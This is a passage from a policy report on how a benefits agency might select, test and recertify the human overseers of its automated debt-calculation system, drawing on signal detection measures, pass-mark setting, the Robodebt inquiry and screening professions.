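| Deciding without the system | Decides simple files | Decides ordinary files | Decides difficult files | Unaided test |
| Using the powers | Cancels a demand and knows whom to ask for a pause | Cancels, pauses and escalates without prompting | Investigates a pause and advises on restarting | Simulated fault, with the time taken |
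| Giving reasons | Names the document that decided the case | Gives a reason that a colleague can confirm from the file | Finds patterns in the whole team's reasons | Sample of written reasons, read by a second person |

The sample job description matches the middle level. The lead overseer supervises the whole system, so the agency would need to write a separate job description for that role that includes time to study error patterns.

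A candidate from outside cannot know the agency's software on the first day, so at recruitment the agency can test benefit calculations and written reasons, and leave the remaining abilities until after training. It should also avoid averaging the six results, because someone who calculates benefits very well but never cancels a demand would have a good average without protecting anyone.

### Who should hold the post

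McClune observes in her opinion article that at many companies, the person who oversees AI already worked there. She also describes senior staff who lost their jobs when their companies adopted AI and returned as contractors to supervise the software that had replaced them. Such contractors may know the work very well, but a company can end the arrangement by not renewing the contract, which is why the sample's protection clause mentions renewal.

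Adding oversight to an existing job lets caseworkers keep calculating benefits themselves, which preserves the skill they need to check the system. Bainbridge warned that full-time monitors could lose this skill. The EDPS similarly recommends rotating operators across tasks so that they do not become habituated. However, caseworkers may spend less time on oversight when their other work grows.

The agency could protect both the skill and the time by reserving whole days. If caseworkers spent three days a week on oversight and two on ordinary cases, each would average 3.6 hours of checking a day. The agency would need 23 caseworkers to cover 80 hours a day (80 ÷ 3.6 = 22.2, rounded up), but they would also do the ordinary work of about nine full-time caseworkers. This is probably better than a permanent team of 14 if the agency can enforce the division, and worse if managers regularly take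 back the oversight days.

The experiments support choosing people with expertise in benefits. The EDPS reaches a similar view for fields such as radiology and credit, where a person without specialist knowledge may be unable to challenge a result. A generalist may still be useful for supervising the whole system, which partly involves comparing error rates.

Lenders already divide such work. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the German research institute HIIG, describes front-desk staff, risk analysts and external agencies working with automated models to judge whether people can repay a loan. The benefits agency could likewise have caseworkers check the demands and an analyst look for unusual patterns, instead of searching for one person who can do both.

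A second overseer may catch what the first one missed. The EDPS describes a sequential arrangement, in which the second person reviews the first person's decision, and a parallel one, in which each decides without knowing the other's view, so neither judgment influences the other.

Suppose two overseers review each demand in parallel, and either can cancel it. Each catches 60 percent of wrong demands and cancels 5 percent of correct ones. If their mistakes are independent, both miss a wrong demand 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

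| | One overseer | Two overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong demands caught (of 20) | 12 | About 17 |
| Correct demands cancelled (of 380) | 19 | About 37 |
| Overseers needed | 14 | 27 |

The gain would probably be smaller in practice because two people who see the same incomplete file will often miss the same error, such as one that only a missing payslip would reveal. A tie-breaker could reduce the number of correct demands they cancel, but would take more time.

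The EDPS checklist recommends more than one independent overseer for decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people. Literally, this covers all 400 demands. An agency that cannot afford 27 overseers could assign two people to each of the 40 largest demands, which would add 8 hours of checking a day and require 15 overseers instead of 14. It should record that this falls short of the checklist. It should also consider whether to select demands by size, because a small demand may do more harm to a poor family.

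### Character or targets

Knowledge and time do not help if an overseer does not want to protect the people affected. Sterz and colleagues include fitting intentions among their conditions for effective oversight, and Levitina wants deployers to set criteria for moral character as well as competence and knowledge. A deployer could try to select people of good character, or change the instructions and rewards that influence whoever holds the post.

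An experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, provides some evidence on both approaches. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who repeatedly chose between two applicants, either to hire one or to lend one money. The applicants were real people, drawn from 528 members of the public who had taken part in two tasks earlier that year. In one, they added up numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received a sum of money that tripled in value and could return any amount of it.

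About a third of the professionals made their 12 choices alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" program that did not use gender or nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" program that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the participants which kind of program they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

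The professionals did not follow either program closely. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that even when a program graded one applicant well above the other, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55 percent of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair program than the generic one. But the recommendations still affected their choices. Professionals without a program tended to prefer women to otherwise similar men. Those with the fair program showed no such preference, and those with the generic program preferred men. The generic program also led them to choose fewer Italians.

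The finding that overseers put the company's interests ahead of fairness comes from interviews with 13 participants who volunteered for them, not from this experiment. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted their company's strategy. One German participant said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination. The interviewees explained their decisions largely by what their employers wanted, though a group of 13 volunteers cannot show how common these views are.

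The experiment gives some support to selecting individuals, because participants' personal attitudes affected their choices. Those who had stated a stronger preference for women or for Italians beforehand chose those applicants more often, with or without a program.

It also shows why such selection would be difficult. Although 51 percent of participants said they preferred male applicants, the group without a program favoured women. Neither the importance participants said they gave to fairness nor their own reports of how much they had relied on the recommendations predicted whether they followed them. These participants had little to lose by answering honestly, whereas job candidates would know which answers the employer wanted.

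Participants in the experiment earned more if the person they chose added more sums or returned more money, and they earned nothing extra for choosing fairly. Many workplaces have similar incentives. Every participant had the same incentives, so the experiment did not test what changing the targets to reward fair decisions would have achieved.

Testimony at the public inquiry into Robodebt supports the EDPS account that the agency's targets rewarded volume over accuracy. A compliance officer described a spreadsheet that ranked staff by the calls they made and the debts they raised. He and some colleagues had noticed early on that the system calculated incomes from false assumptions. Managers told them that their role was to carry out the policy, not to question it.

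*Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes how other public servants, quoted anonymously in the inquiry's report, felt silenced when they raised concerns, and how some left. A later report on officials' conduct found that colleagues often saw criticism as delaying the government's policy, according to the broadcaster SBS.

Better targets for compliance officers could have solved only part of the problem, because officers may never have seen many of the debts. According to extracts from the inquiry's report, published by the association Self-Employed Australia, the predicted savings depended on handling most cases entirely online. The aim was to "reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement" in the department.

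Changing targets still looks like a better first remedy than selecting staff by character. Robodebt already had staff who recognised the errors and were willing to object, so recruiting more people like them would have achieved little while managers kept dismissing their objections. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including genuine consultation with frontline staff and a process for managers to review and answer staff feedback, but it did not recommend selecting frontline staff by character. Gaudeul and colleagues likewise recommend moving from reliance on individual overseers to a system that monitors the results of their decisions. The evidence for changing targets first is one failed scheme and a small set of interviews, and no trial has compared the two remedies.

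Selection still has a place, because an overseer may be prejudiced even in a well-run agency. The agency can test how overseers behave instead of asking them whether they are fair. It can require them to declare personal interests, and it can give them pairs of practice files that differ only in the claimant's name and nationality, with the two files in each pair given weeks apart. People's decisions also vary from day to day, so a difference on one pair proves little, but a consistent difference over many pairs would be evidence of partiality. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which could help those who discriminate without noticing.

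A new target can create its own problems. If the agency rewarded its overseers for cancelling demands, they would cancel correct ones. The agency could instead have a second person recheck a random sample of accepted and cancelled demands, and judge the team by the share of decisions that were right. Counting successful appeals would be cheaper, but it would leave out claimants who found the appeal too difficult and paid money they did not owe.

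## Designing the test: measures, number of cases and pass mark

The sample job description includes a test of each overseer's abilities before they start and at least once a year afterwards. An agency could save time by replacing the test with a checklist of items such as "The overseer has completed training on automation bias". Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast such checklists with empirical tests, in which overseers work with a system while assessors record whether they detect and correct its errors. Checklists are cheap, but an organisation can tick every item even if its overseers catch no errors. Empirical tests measure how well overseers catch errors, but they need people who can design a study, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the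 two, with a test wherever a checklist leaves doubt. A completed course always leaves doubt about whether someone can recognise a wrong demand, so the agency will need a test.

### Why agreement and override rates mislead

The easiest figure to collect is how often an overseer agrees with the system, because the software already records it. A well-known example comes from VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the program adds up the weighted answers, and the resulting risk level determines the police protection the woman receives. According to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), officers kept the program's risk level in 95 percent of cases.

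Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, concludes that officers were delegating their judgment to the program. The EDPS notes more cautiously that high agreement may also reflect trust in the tool. The percentage is consistent with both explanations. If the program was wrong in 5 percent of cases, the officers may have corrected every error. If it was wrong in 20 percent, they missed at least three-quarters of its errors. The figure is also dated, because Eticas took it from a 2014 source and the police have since changed the questionnaire.

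The 95 percent is also harder to interpret because officers could raise the risk level but never lower it, so the figure includes every case in which an officer thought the level too high but could not change it. The current protocol, in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), took effect on 30 June 2025 and keeps this restriction. Officers may raise the level if they see signs of danger that the questionnaire does not cover. The restriction is there for a good reason, since underestimating the danger can lead to a death. But it means that the officers' agreement rate is not comparable with that of benefits overseers who may change a demand either way.

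Later events do not settle who was right, either, because a high risk level brings police protection, which may prevent the attack the program predicted. Eticas cites researchers who point out that the police cannot leave a comparison group unprotected to find out. The benefits agency has an easier task, because payslips usually prove whether a claimant owed the money.

An override rate is 100 percent minus the agreement rate, so it misleads in the same way. At the agency, 20 of the 400 demands in a day are wrong, which is 5 percent. An overseer who cancelled 5 percent of demands at random, without opening a file, would have an override rate equal to the error rate, but would on average cancel only 1 of the 20 wrong demands, along with 19 correct ones.

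The share of right decisions is not a much better measure. An overseer who accepts every demand is right 95 percent of the time. One who catches 14 of the 20 wrong demands but wrongly cancels 38 correct ones is right only 89 percent of the time, although claimants are far better off with the second overseer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly argues that studies of human-AI decisions that measure only accuracy and agreement do not show whether a system has changed how much evidence people want before they decide.

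The EDPS checklist lists error detection rate and override frequency as example performance indicators. The agency should record overrides, since a sudden change in their frequency should be explained, but it should not grade anyone on how many they make.

### Detection rate, false override rate, d′ and c

To grade overseers, the agency needs cases whose right answer it knows. It can then calculate two rates:

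- Detection rate = wrong outputs the overseer overrides ÷ all wrong outputs
- False override rate = correct outputs the overseer overrides ÷ all correct outputs

Suppose two overseers each check the same 100 demands, of which 20 are wrong.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong demands caught (of 20) | 14 | 18 |
| Correct demands overridden (of 80) | 8 | 32 |
| Detection rate | 70% | 90% |
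| False override rate | 10% | 40% |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 86 | 66 |

B catches more errors, but B also overrides half of everything. From the detection rates alone, the agency cannot tell whether B is better at recognising wrong demands or simply quicker to cancel. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as spotting a tumour on a scan, separates the two possibilities. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to overseers who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses it for people who check AI-assisted work. In the terms used here, its two measures are:

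- d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false override rate)
- c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false override rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.2816 and z(10%) is −1.2816. Most spreadsheets can calculate it.

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well an overseer tells wrong outputs from correct ones. Someone who overrides outputs at random scores 0, however many they override. The criterion (c) measures how much evidence the overseer wants before overriding. It is positive for someone reluctant to override and negative for someone who overrides readily. At 0, the overseer misses wrong outputs at the same rate as they override correct ones.

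| | z(detection) | z(false override) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 0.5244 | −1.2816 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Overseer B | 1.2816 | −0.2533 | 1.53 | −0.51 |

On these figures, A is slightly better at telling wrong demands from correct ones, and B's higher detection rate comes from a lower threshold for cancelling. If the whole team worked like B, the agency would catch 18 of the 20 wrong demands each day but would also cancel 152 correct ones. With a team like A, it would catch 14 wrong demands and cancel 38 correct ones.

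A higher d′ is always better, but the best c depends on the job. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who receive advice from an AI and finds that a neutral attitude works best if the two are similarly accurate, while a person should accept more advice if the AI is the more accurate one. (Its c has the opposite sign, so a negative value there means readiness to accept.) *Measuring the Human Contribution* gives a formula that takes account of the consequences as well. If the agency counts only the harm from mistakes, the formula becomes:

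β* = (share of correct outputs ÷ share of wrong outputs) × (harm of a false override ÷ harm of a missed error)

The overseer should cancel a demand only when the evidence in its file is at least β* times as likely if the demand is wrong as if it is correct. The best criterion, c, is the natural logarithm of β* divided by d′. At the agency, 95 percent of demands are correct and 5 percent wrong, a ratio of 19. If the agency considers a missed error ten times as harmful as a false override, β* is 19 ÷ 10, or 1.9. The best c for A is then 0.642 ÷ 1.806, or about 0.36, which is almost exactly A's current criterion. For B it is about 0.42, so B cancels far too readily for this workload. The factor of ten is an assumption, and a different factor would change the best c.

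A perfect score can't be used directly, because z(100%) is infinite. One common correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution* recommends, adds half a case to the number caught and one to the total. An overseer who catches all 20 wrong demands then gets 20.5 ÷ 21, or 97.6 percent, and a z of 1.98. With only five wrong demands, a perfect score becomes 5.5 ÷ 6 and z falls to 1.38, so a short test cannot distinguish a very good overseer from a good one. The agency should apply the correction to everyone, which would lower A's d′ from 1.81 to about 1.75.

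The theory also assumes that suspicion varies smoothly from file to file. Benefit files are often more clear-cut, because the error is obvious once an overseer opens the right payslip. The agency should therefore treat d′ and c as summaries and always report the two rates beside them.

It should also break down the detection rate by type of error. Suppose that of the 20 wrong demands, seven involve unevenly earned income, seven use another person's tax record and six involve a missing letter. An overseer who catches the first fourteen but none of the last six scores 70 percent, yet would let through every wrong demand with a missing letter. Bahner's trainees practised on one type of failure and then missed another, which suggests that such gaps are common.

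### Five instruments

No single test covers the six abilities in the competency matrix. The agency can cover them with five instruments.

| Instrument | Abilities in the matrix | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | Calculating benefits; explaining the system | Whether the overseer knows the rules, the system's data and its known failures | Whether the overseer uses this knowledge when a plausible output is on the screen |
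| Seeded cases | Telling wrong demands from correct ones; using the powers | Detection rate and false override rate | How the overseer handles errors that nobody thought to include |
| Unaided test | Deciding without the system; calculating benefits | Whether the overseer can still do the underlying work | Whether the overseer would reject a wrong output |
| Sample of real decisions | Giving reasons; telling wrong demands from correct ones | How the overseer works under the usual pressure | A precise detection rate for one person |
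| Interview about past overrides | Giving reasons; explaining the system; using the powers | How the overseer reasons and what gets in the way of overriding | Errors the overseer never noticed |

The knowledge test can be an hour of questions on the benefit rules and the agency's two pages about how its system works. Good questions are based on what the overseer does every week, such as "Which document would you need before accepting this demand to a fruit picker?", because a question like "What is automation bias?" tests memory.

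Knowledge is necessary but easy to overrate, as the case of the British hiring manager showed. Spain's new VioGén protocol requires staff with access to personal data to renew their data protection training periodically, and units must keep evidence that they passed. That evidence does not show whether an officer would recognise a woman in danger whom the program had rated as low risk.

The agency can build seeded cases from closed files, such as demands that claimants successfully appealed. It restores each file to its state on the day of the decision, with the wrong demand included and any later correction removed. It also needs demands that proved correct so that it can calculate a false override rate. Overseers should have 12 minutes per case, as they do at work, because they would probably find more errors with unlimited time.

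Two experts should decide each case independently before it enters the test. If they disagree, the agency has no right answer to mark against. But leaving out every disputed case makes the test easier than real work. Langer, Lazar and Baum add that some questions, such as whether a result is fair, may have no agreed answer. The agency could assess the overseer's reasons on these questions in the interview instead of scoring the decision.

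Some files also lack the evidence to decide either way, and the right response is to hold the demand and ask the claimant for payslips. In a similar situation, where something breaks no written rule, *Measuring the Human Contribution* counts cancelling it as a false alarm and says the person should raise the matter with whoever has to decide it. The test should therefore offer "hold and ask" as an answer. The agency should score these files separately, because an overseer who holds everything would otherwise appear to catch every error.

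Seeded cases can also test stop authority. The job description requires a pause at five demands with the same fault, so a test day could contain six. The assessor would note whether the overseer paused the system and how long it took.

The agency can hide seeded cases in the daily work instead of holding a separate test. Overseers then do not know which demands are tests, so it is harder for them to make a special effort. The EDPS checklist recommends injecting such cases regularly and recording accuracy and speed, but only where this neither impairs operators' performance nor affects individuals. The agency's software must therefore block every seeded demand from reaching a real claimant, even if the overseer approves it.

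In the unaided test, the overseer works out what the claimant owes from the payslips, letters and tax record, without seeing the system's figure. A poor result suggests that the overseer lacks the skill to check the system's figures, but a good result does not rule out automation bias.

Comparing an overseer's unaided score with their score on seeded cases is more informative than either score alone. Suppose an overseer solves 17 of 20 files unaided but catches only 12 of 20 comparable errors when the system's wrong figure is on the screen. The system's output may have caused the five additional mistakes, but one set of files may also have been harder. The agency can control for difficulty by giving half the team set 1 unaided and set 2 with the system, and the other half the reverse. For one person, a gap of 17 to 12 could still be chance. If the whole team of 14 showed the same gap, with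 238 of 280 right unaided and 168 of 280 with the system, chance would be a very poor explanation, and the agency should look at the screen design and the training before blaming individuals.

**Sample of real decisions.** A second person rechecks decisions the overseer has already made. This is the only one of the five that covers ordinary work, with its interruptions and backlog. The EDPS checklist gives 10 percent of the logs as an example sampling rate and calls for different types of outcome in the sample. Rechecking 40 of the agency's 400 daily decisions at 12 minutes each would take 8 hours, more than one overseer's working day.

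Even a 10 percent sample provides little information about any one overseer. At 1.5 wrong demands per overseer a day, it would include about one wrong demand every seven working days, so collecting 20 would take about 133 working days.

The agency can save time by rechecking all of an overseer's overrides but only a tenth of the acceptances, provided it multiplies the number of errors found among the acceptances by ten. Suppose an overseer handled 600 demands in a month and overrode 30, of which 18 were wrong. The second person rechecks 57 of the 570 accepted demands and finds one error, which suggests about ten in all. The estimated detection rate is 18 out of 28, or 64 percent. With two errors instead of one, the estimate would have been 18 out of 38, or 47 percent. Because a single file changes the result by 17 percentage points, the agency should use such samples to judge the team or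 look for warning signs, rather than to pass or fail an individual.

**Interview about past overrides.** The assessor selects several of the overseer's overrides, some justified and some not, without revealing which is which. With the file as it stood at the time, the overseer explains what prompted each override, which document they relied on and what would have changed the decision. The answers let the assessor tell whether a justified override came from a careful check or a lucky guess, which the log doesn't show.

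The conversation can also reveal things that no log contains. In Poland, researchers learned only from an adviser's own account that she adjusted answers instead of overriding the profile. An assessor should ask whether the overseer ever wanted to override but did not, and why.

The weak point of an interview about overrides is that it relies on memory, and people can construct a good reason after the event. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn of a similar problem with organisations that defend their oversight arrangements in hindsight. The assessor can compare the overseer's explanation with the one-sentence reason the overseer wrote at the time. The interview also leaves out errors the overseer accepted, so the assessor could add one or two of those from the sample of real decisions.

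### How many cases the test needs

Overseer A caught 14 of 20 wrong demands, but another 20 might have brought 12 or 17. A confidence interval gives the range of true detection rates that are reasonably compatible with the score. For small tests, statisticians often use the Wilson interval. If p is the observed share and n the number of cases, its 95 percent limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

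For 14 out of 20, this gives an interval of about 48 to 85 percent, so A may catch fewer than half of all wrong demands or more than four-fifths. With 70 out of 100, the interval would shrink to about 60 to 78 percent.

B caught 18 of 20 errors, which gives an interval of 70 to 97 percent. This overlaps with A's interval, so the test has not established that B catches more errors. But there is little doubt that B overrides more correct demands, because the intervals for those rates, based on 80 cases each, are 5 to 19 percent for A and 30 to 51 percent for B.

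The same uncertainty affects who passes. Suppose the agency requires overseers to catch 80 percent of the wrong demands in the test. The following table shows the chance that a person with a given true detection rate would pass, for tests of different lengths.

| Wrong demands in the test | Pass mark | True rate 60% | True rate 80% | True rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 17% | 68% | 93% |
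| 20 | 16 | 5% | 63% | 96% |
| 40 | 32 | 1% | 59% | 98% |

If the test includes ten wrong demands, about one in six overseers who miss 40 percent of errors would pass. With 20 wrong demands, about one in twenty would. A longer test also makes very good overseers less likely to fail by chance.

However, a longer test does not help someone whose true rate equals the pass mark, who passes about six times in ten at any of these lengths. If the agency wants people with a true rate of 80 percent to pass reliably, it has to set the mark lower. With a mark of 15 out of 20, 80 percent of those people would pass, but so would 13 percent of people with a true rate of 60 percent. The agency has to decide whether it is worse to fail a competent overseer or to pass an incompetent one.

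The test also needs a limit on false overrides, or B would pass with a high score. A limit of 8 false overrides in 80 correct demands would pass 98 percent of overseers whose true false override rate is 5 percent, but only about 1 percent of those whose true rate is 20 percent. A would just meet this limit and B would clearly exceed it. But A caught only 14 wrong demands, short of the pass mark of 16, so neither would pass the whole test.

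At 12 minutes a case, a 100-case test takes each overseer 20 hours. For 14 overseers that is 280 hours, as much checking as the whole team does in three and a half days. A test with 20 wrong and 20 correct demands would take each overseer 8 hours, but the agency would learn much less about false overrides. Ten wrong demands might be enough for a practice session but are too few for a decision that affects someone's job.

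### Setting the pass mark

So far the mark of 16 out of 20 has been arbitrary. A common way to justify such a number is the Angoff method, named after the American psychologist William Angoff, who described it in 1971. It works in four steps:

1. The agency assembles a panel of people who know the work well, such as experienced overseers and a benefits lawyer.
2. The panel agrees on a description of an overseer who is only just good enough for the post.
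3. For each case, every panellist estimates the probability that this borderline overseer would get it right.
4. The agency averages the estimates for each case and adds up the averages. The sum is the pass mark.

For a missing-letter case, for example, three panellists might estimate 50, 60 and 70 percent, an average of 60 percent. The whole test might look like this:

| Type of wrong demand | Number of cases | Average estimate | Expected number caught |
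|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's tax record | 8 | 95% | 7.6 |
| Year's income spread evenly | 8 | 75% | 6.0 |
| Missing letter | 4 | 60% | 2.4 |
| Total | 20 | | 16.0 |

The pass mark depends on how hard the cases are. If the agency replaced four of the tax-record cases with missing-letter cases next year, the expected number would fall to 14.6, and a mark of 16 would fail people who had met the old standard. The panel can set the limit for false overrides in the same way, by estimating how often the borderline overseer would wrongly cancel each correct demand.

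Estimating is the weak step, because experts find it hard to imagine someone less able than themselves and may forget how difficult a case looked before they knew the answer. Many panels therefore make a first estimate, see how real candidates performed on the cases, discuss their differences and estimate again. The agency could get these results by having a few overseers try the test beforehand. If the panellists still disagree widely about a case, it may be ambiguous and should probably come out of the test.

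The method estimates what a borderline overseer can do, not what claimants are entitled to expect. Overseers who catch 80 percent of wrong demands still let four a day through. If management finds that unacceptable, raising the pass mark alone will not solve the problem, because that does not make the evidence in the files clearer. The agency would have to improve the system or the information on the screen, or allow more time for each case.

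### A test full of errors and a job with few

One demand in five is wrong in the 100-case test, compared with one in twenty in daily work. The test may therefore overstate how well overseers catch wrong demands at work, because people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare.

The evidence comes mainly from visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of bags. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an experiment with artificial baggage in which the share of missed targets rose fourfold when targets appeared in 1 percent of images instead of 50 percent. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of targets that appear in 10 percent of cases or fewer.

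Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people were about as able to tell them from distractions (no reliable change in d′), but they wanted more evidence before reporting one (a large change in c). Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The true effect may be smaller than the pooled average, since smaller studies tended to find larger shifts and the researchers could not obtain data for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

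For the agency, the finding would mean that an overseer's threshold rises between the test room and the office. Suppose A keeps the same d′ of 1.81 but c rises by 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration:

| | In the test | At work |
|---|---|---|
| c | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Detection rate | 70% | 51% |
| False override rate | 10% | 4% |
| Share of all demands overridden in daily work, at this threshold | 13% | 6% |

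A would then catch about 10 of every 20 wrong demands instead of 14, without having become any less skilled.

Part of such a shift is reasonable. If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a false override, the formula for β* puts A's ideal c at about −0.51 when a fifth of demands are wrong and 0.36 when a twentieth are. An overseer who senses that a test is full of errors is right to become more suspicious, but their detection rate on the test will not carry over to the job.

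Researchers do not agree on why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attribute the misses mainly to lapses of attention. If they are right, people could also score better on a test than they perform at work because they concentrate harder when someone is assessing them. An overseer who has to compare two figures in every benefit file may be less affected than someone scanning an X-ray image for an unexpected shape. The percentages from visual search are therefore not a safe guide to a benefits office, but the direction of the effect is reason enough not to treat a test score as a forecast of performance at work.

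A test as realistic as the job would take 80 hours per overseer, because including 20 wrong demands at a rate of 5 percent requires 400 cases. Hidden seeded cases are a quicker way to measure people while errors remain rare, but they can change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 percent of the ordinary displays. For half of the students, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays that always contained a T among 250 ordinary ones, and told them afterwards where it was. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays when the extra ones were included, and false alarms remained rare.

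In a further experiment with two targets, the benefit was greater for the target that appeared more often in the extra displays. The benefit apparently came from the impression that targets were common, not from the feedback alone. An agency that seeds only tax-record errors may therefore make its overseers better at spotting those errors but learn nothing about whether they notice missing letters.

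Seeding one wrong demand a day for each overseer would raise the share of errors from 5 percent to about 8 percent, perhaps enough to make overseers more alert than usual. Seeding one every 11 working days would raise it only to 5.3 percent and still provide 20 cases in a working year of 220 days. If the agency prefers the higher rate because it helps overseers catch real errors, it should keep that rate all year. Otherwise its figures would come from a period when overseers were unusually alert.

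Feedback needs similar care. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in studies that told people after every case whether they had been right, probably because most of that feedback told them there had been nothing to find. Feedback on practice files is unlikely to have this effect because the files contain plenty of errors. But telling overseers hundreds of times a month that they were right to accept a demand could teach them to expect no errors.

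The override log is a poor measure on its own but is useful alongside a test result. If A applied the same threshold in daily work as in the test, A would override about 13 percent of demands. If the logged rate is only 6 percent, and the test cases were about as difficult as real ones, A is probably more reluctant to override at work than in the test. The cause could be the rarity of errors, haste or a manager who dislikes cancellations. To find out which, the agency can use the interview and a larger sample of the demands A accepted.

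## How often to review, and what other professions do

A test measures how well an overseer worked on one day. Skills can fade afterwards, and an update can change the errors the system makes, so the agency has to decide when to test again. The EDPS checklist includes periodic tests but does not specify how often to hold them. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), a proposal for AI in regulated finance, recommends that firms measure overseers' competence before automating the work. Overseers would then do regular exercises on realistic cases, complete a minimum amount of practice and be recertified. The early measurement is worth copying because without it an agency cannot tell whether using the system has weakened its staff's skills.

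Few organisations have published a review schedule for overseers of automated decisions, but other professions have long used regular tests. Airport screeners and breast-screening readers search images for things that rarely appear, and reactor operators watch machinery that seldom fails. In all three jobs, ordinary work provides few chances to see whether someone can still do the hardest part.

### Why daily work is too slow a test

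An overseer at the invented agency checks 30 demands a day. At the current error rate of 5 percent, an average of 1.5 are wrong, so the overseer needs about 13 working days to see 20 wrong demands. If better software cut the error rate to 0.5 percent, seeing 20 would take about 133 working days, or seven months.

| Error rate | Wrong demands met per day | Working days to meet 20 | Demands checked in that time | Hours to recheck them all |
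|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 13 | 400 | 80 |
| 0.5% | 0.15 | 133 | 4,000 | 800 |

The last column shows the larger obstacle. The overseer's log does not show which demands were wrong, so a second person would have to recheck every one, at 12 minutes each. For a single overseer at the lower error rate, this would take 800 hours. A test with 100 prepared cases contains the same number of errors, 20, and takes 20 hours.

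Assessing overseers through their daily work takes even longer if the agency wants to know about each type of error. With three equally common types, an overseer would need 40 working days to encounter 20 of each at the current error rate and 400 at the lower one, so the agency can learn less about overseers from their daily work as the software becomes more accurate.

### Airport X-ray screeners

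Airport screeners rarely see real threats, so airports add artificial ones to their normal work. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener does not know in advance which images contain one. The software records whether the screener finds it, and afterwards reveals that it was fictional.

The rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which the UK kept in its own version after leaving the EU. In the UK version, people who operate X-ray equipment must recertify at least every three years. Between certifications they need regular practice, which can take either of two forms:

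- **Separate sessions.** Screeners spend at least six hours in every six months on image recognition training and tests. The image library must show at least 250 different threat articles from various angles, in an unpredictable order. Alternatively, the sessions can use the projected images that screeners most often miss, together with recent images of relevant threats.
- **Projection during work.** The library must contain at least 6,000 images of at least 1,500 threat articles, and the screener must spend at least a third of working hours on equipment that uses it.

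Employers must also evaluate each screener every six months, share the result with that person and adapt later training to the weaknesses they find.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (European Commission, 2025) made the EU's recertification rules for X-ray screeners more detailed. Since January 2026, screeners have had to pass three parts: a theory test or panel interview, a practical test or an evaluation of performance at work, and a standardised image test. The images must vary in difficulty and cover every category of prohibited article relevant to the screener's job. The regulation sets no numerical pass mark, but each country must standardise its process. Screeners who do not recertify within a reasonable time, normally no more than three months, lose their security entitlements.

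There is some evidence that the practice works. Koller, Hardmeier and colleagues (2008), in *Investigating training, transfer and viewpoint effects resulting from recurrent CBT of X-Ray image interpretation*, found that screeners detected more threats in test images after months of regular computer-based training. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, students found more of the ordinary targets when extra displays with a target were added, which suggests that projection may itself keep people alert. Neither result shows that three years is the right interval for recertification.

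### UK breast-screening readers

Readers in the UK's breast-screening programme examine mammograms and decide which women need further tests. The programme expects them to read at least 5,000 cases a year. Screening finds cancer in roughly nine of every 1,000 women, so a reader who meets that minimum might see about 45 cancers a year. Readers may not learn that they missed a cancer for years, because the programme normally invites women only every three years.

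PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening) gives readers a faster check. Readers usually assess two sets of 60 difficult cases a year. They mark suspicious areas, decide whether they would recall the woman, and then compare their answers with expert opinion and laboratory results. Chen, Taib and colleagues (2023) used two of these sets in *Performance of a Breast Cancer Detection AI Algorithm Using the Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening Scheme*. The two sets had 70 cancerous breasts between them, so one set can contain about as many cancers as a reader sees in nine months of work.

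PERFORMS is more like a warning system than a licensing exam. It has no fixed pass mark. The organisers compare readers with one another and identify those with unusually low results, who can then receive support.

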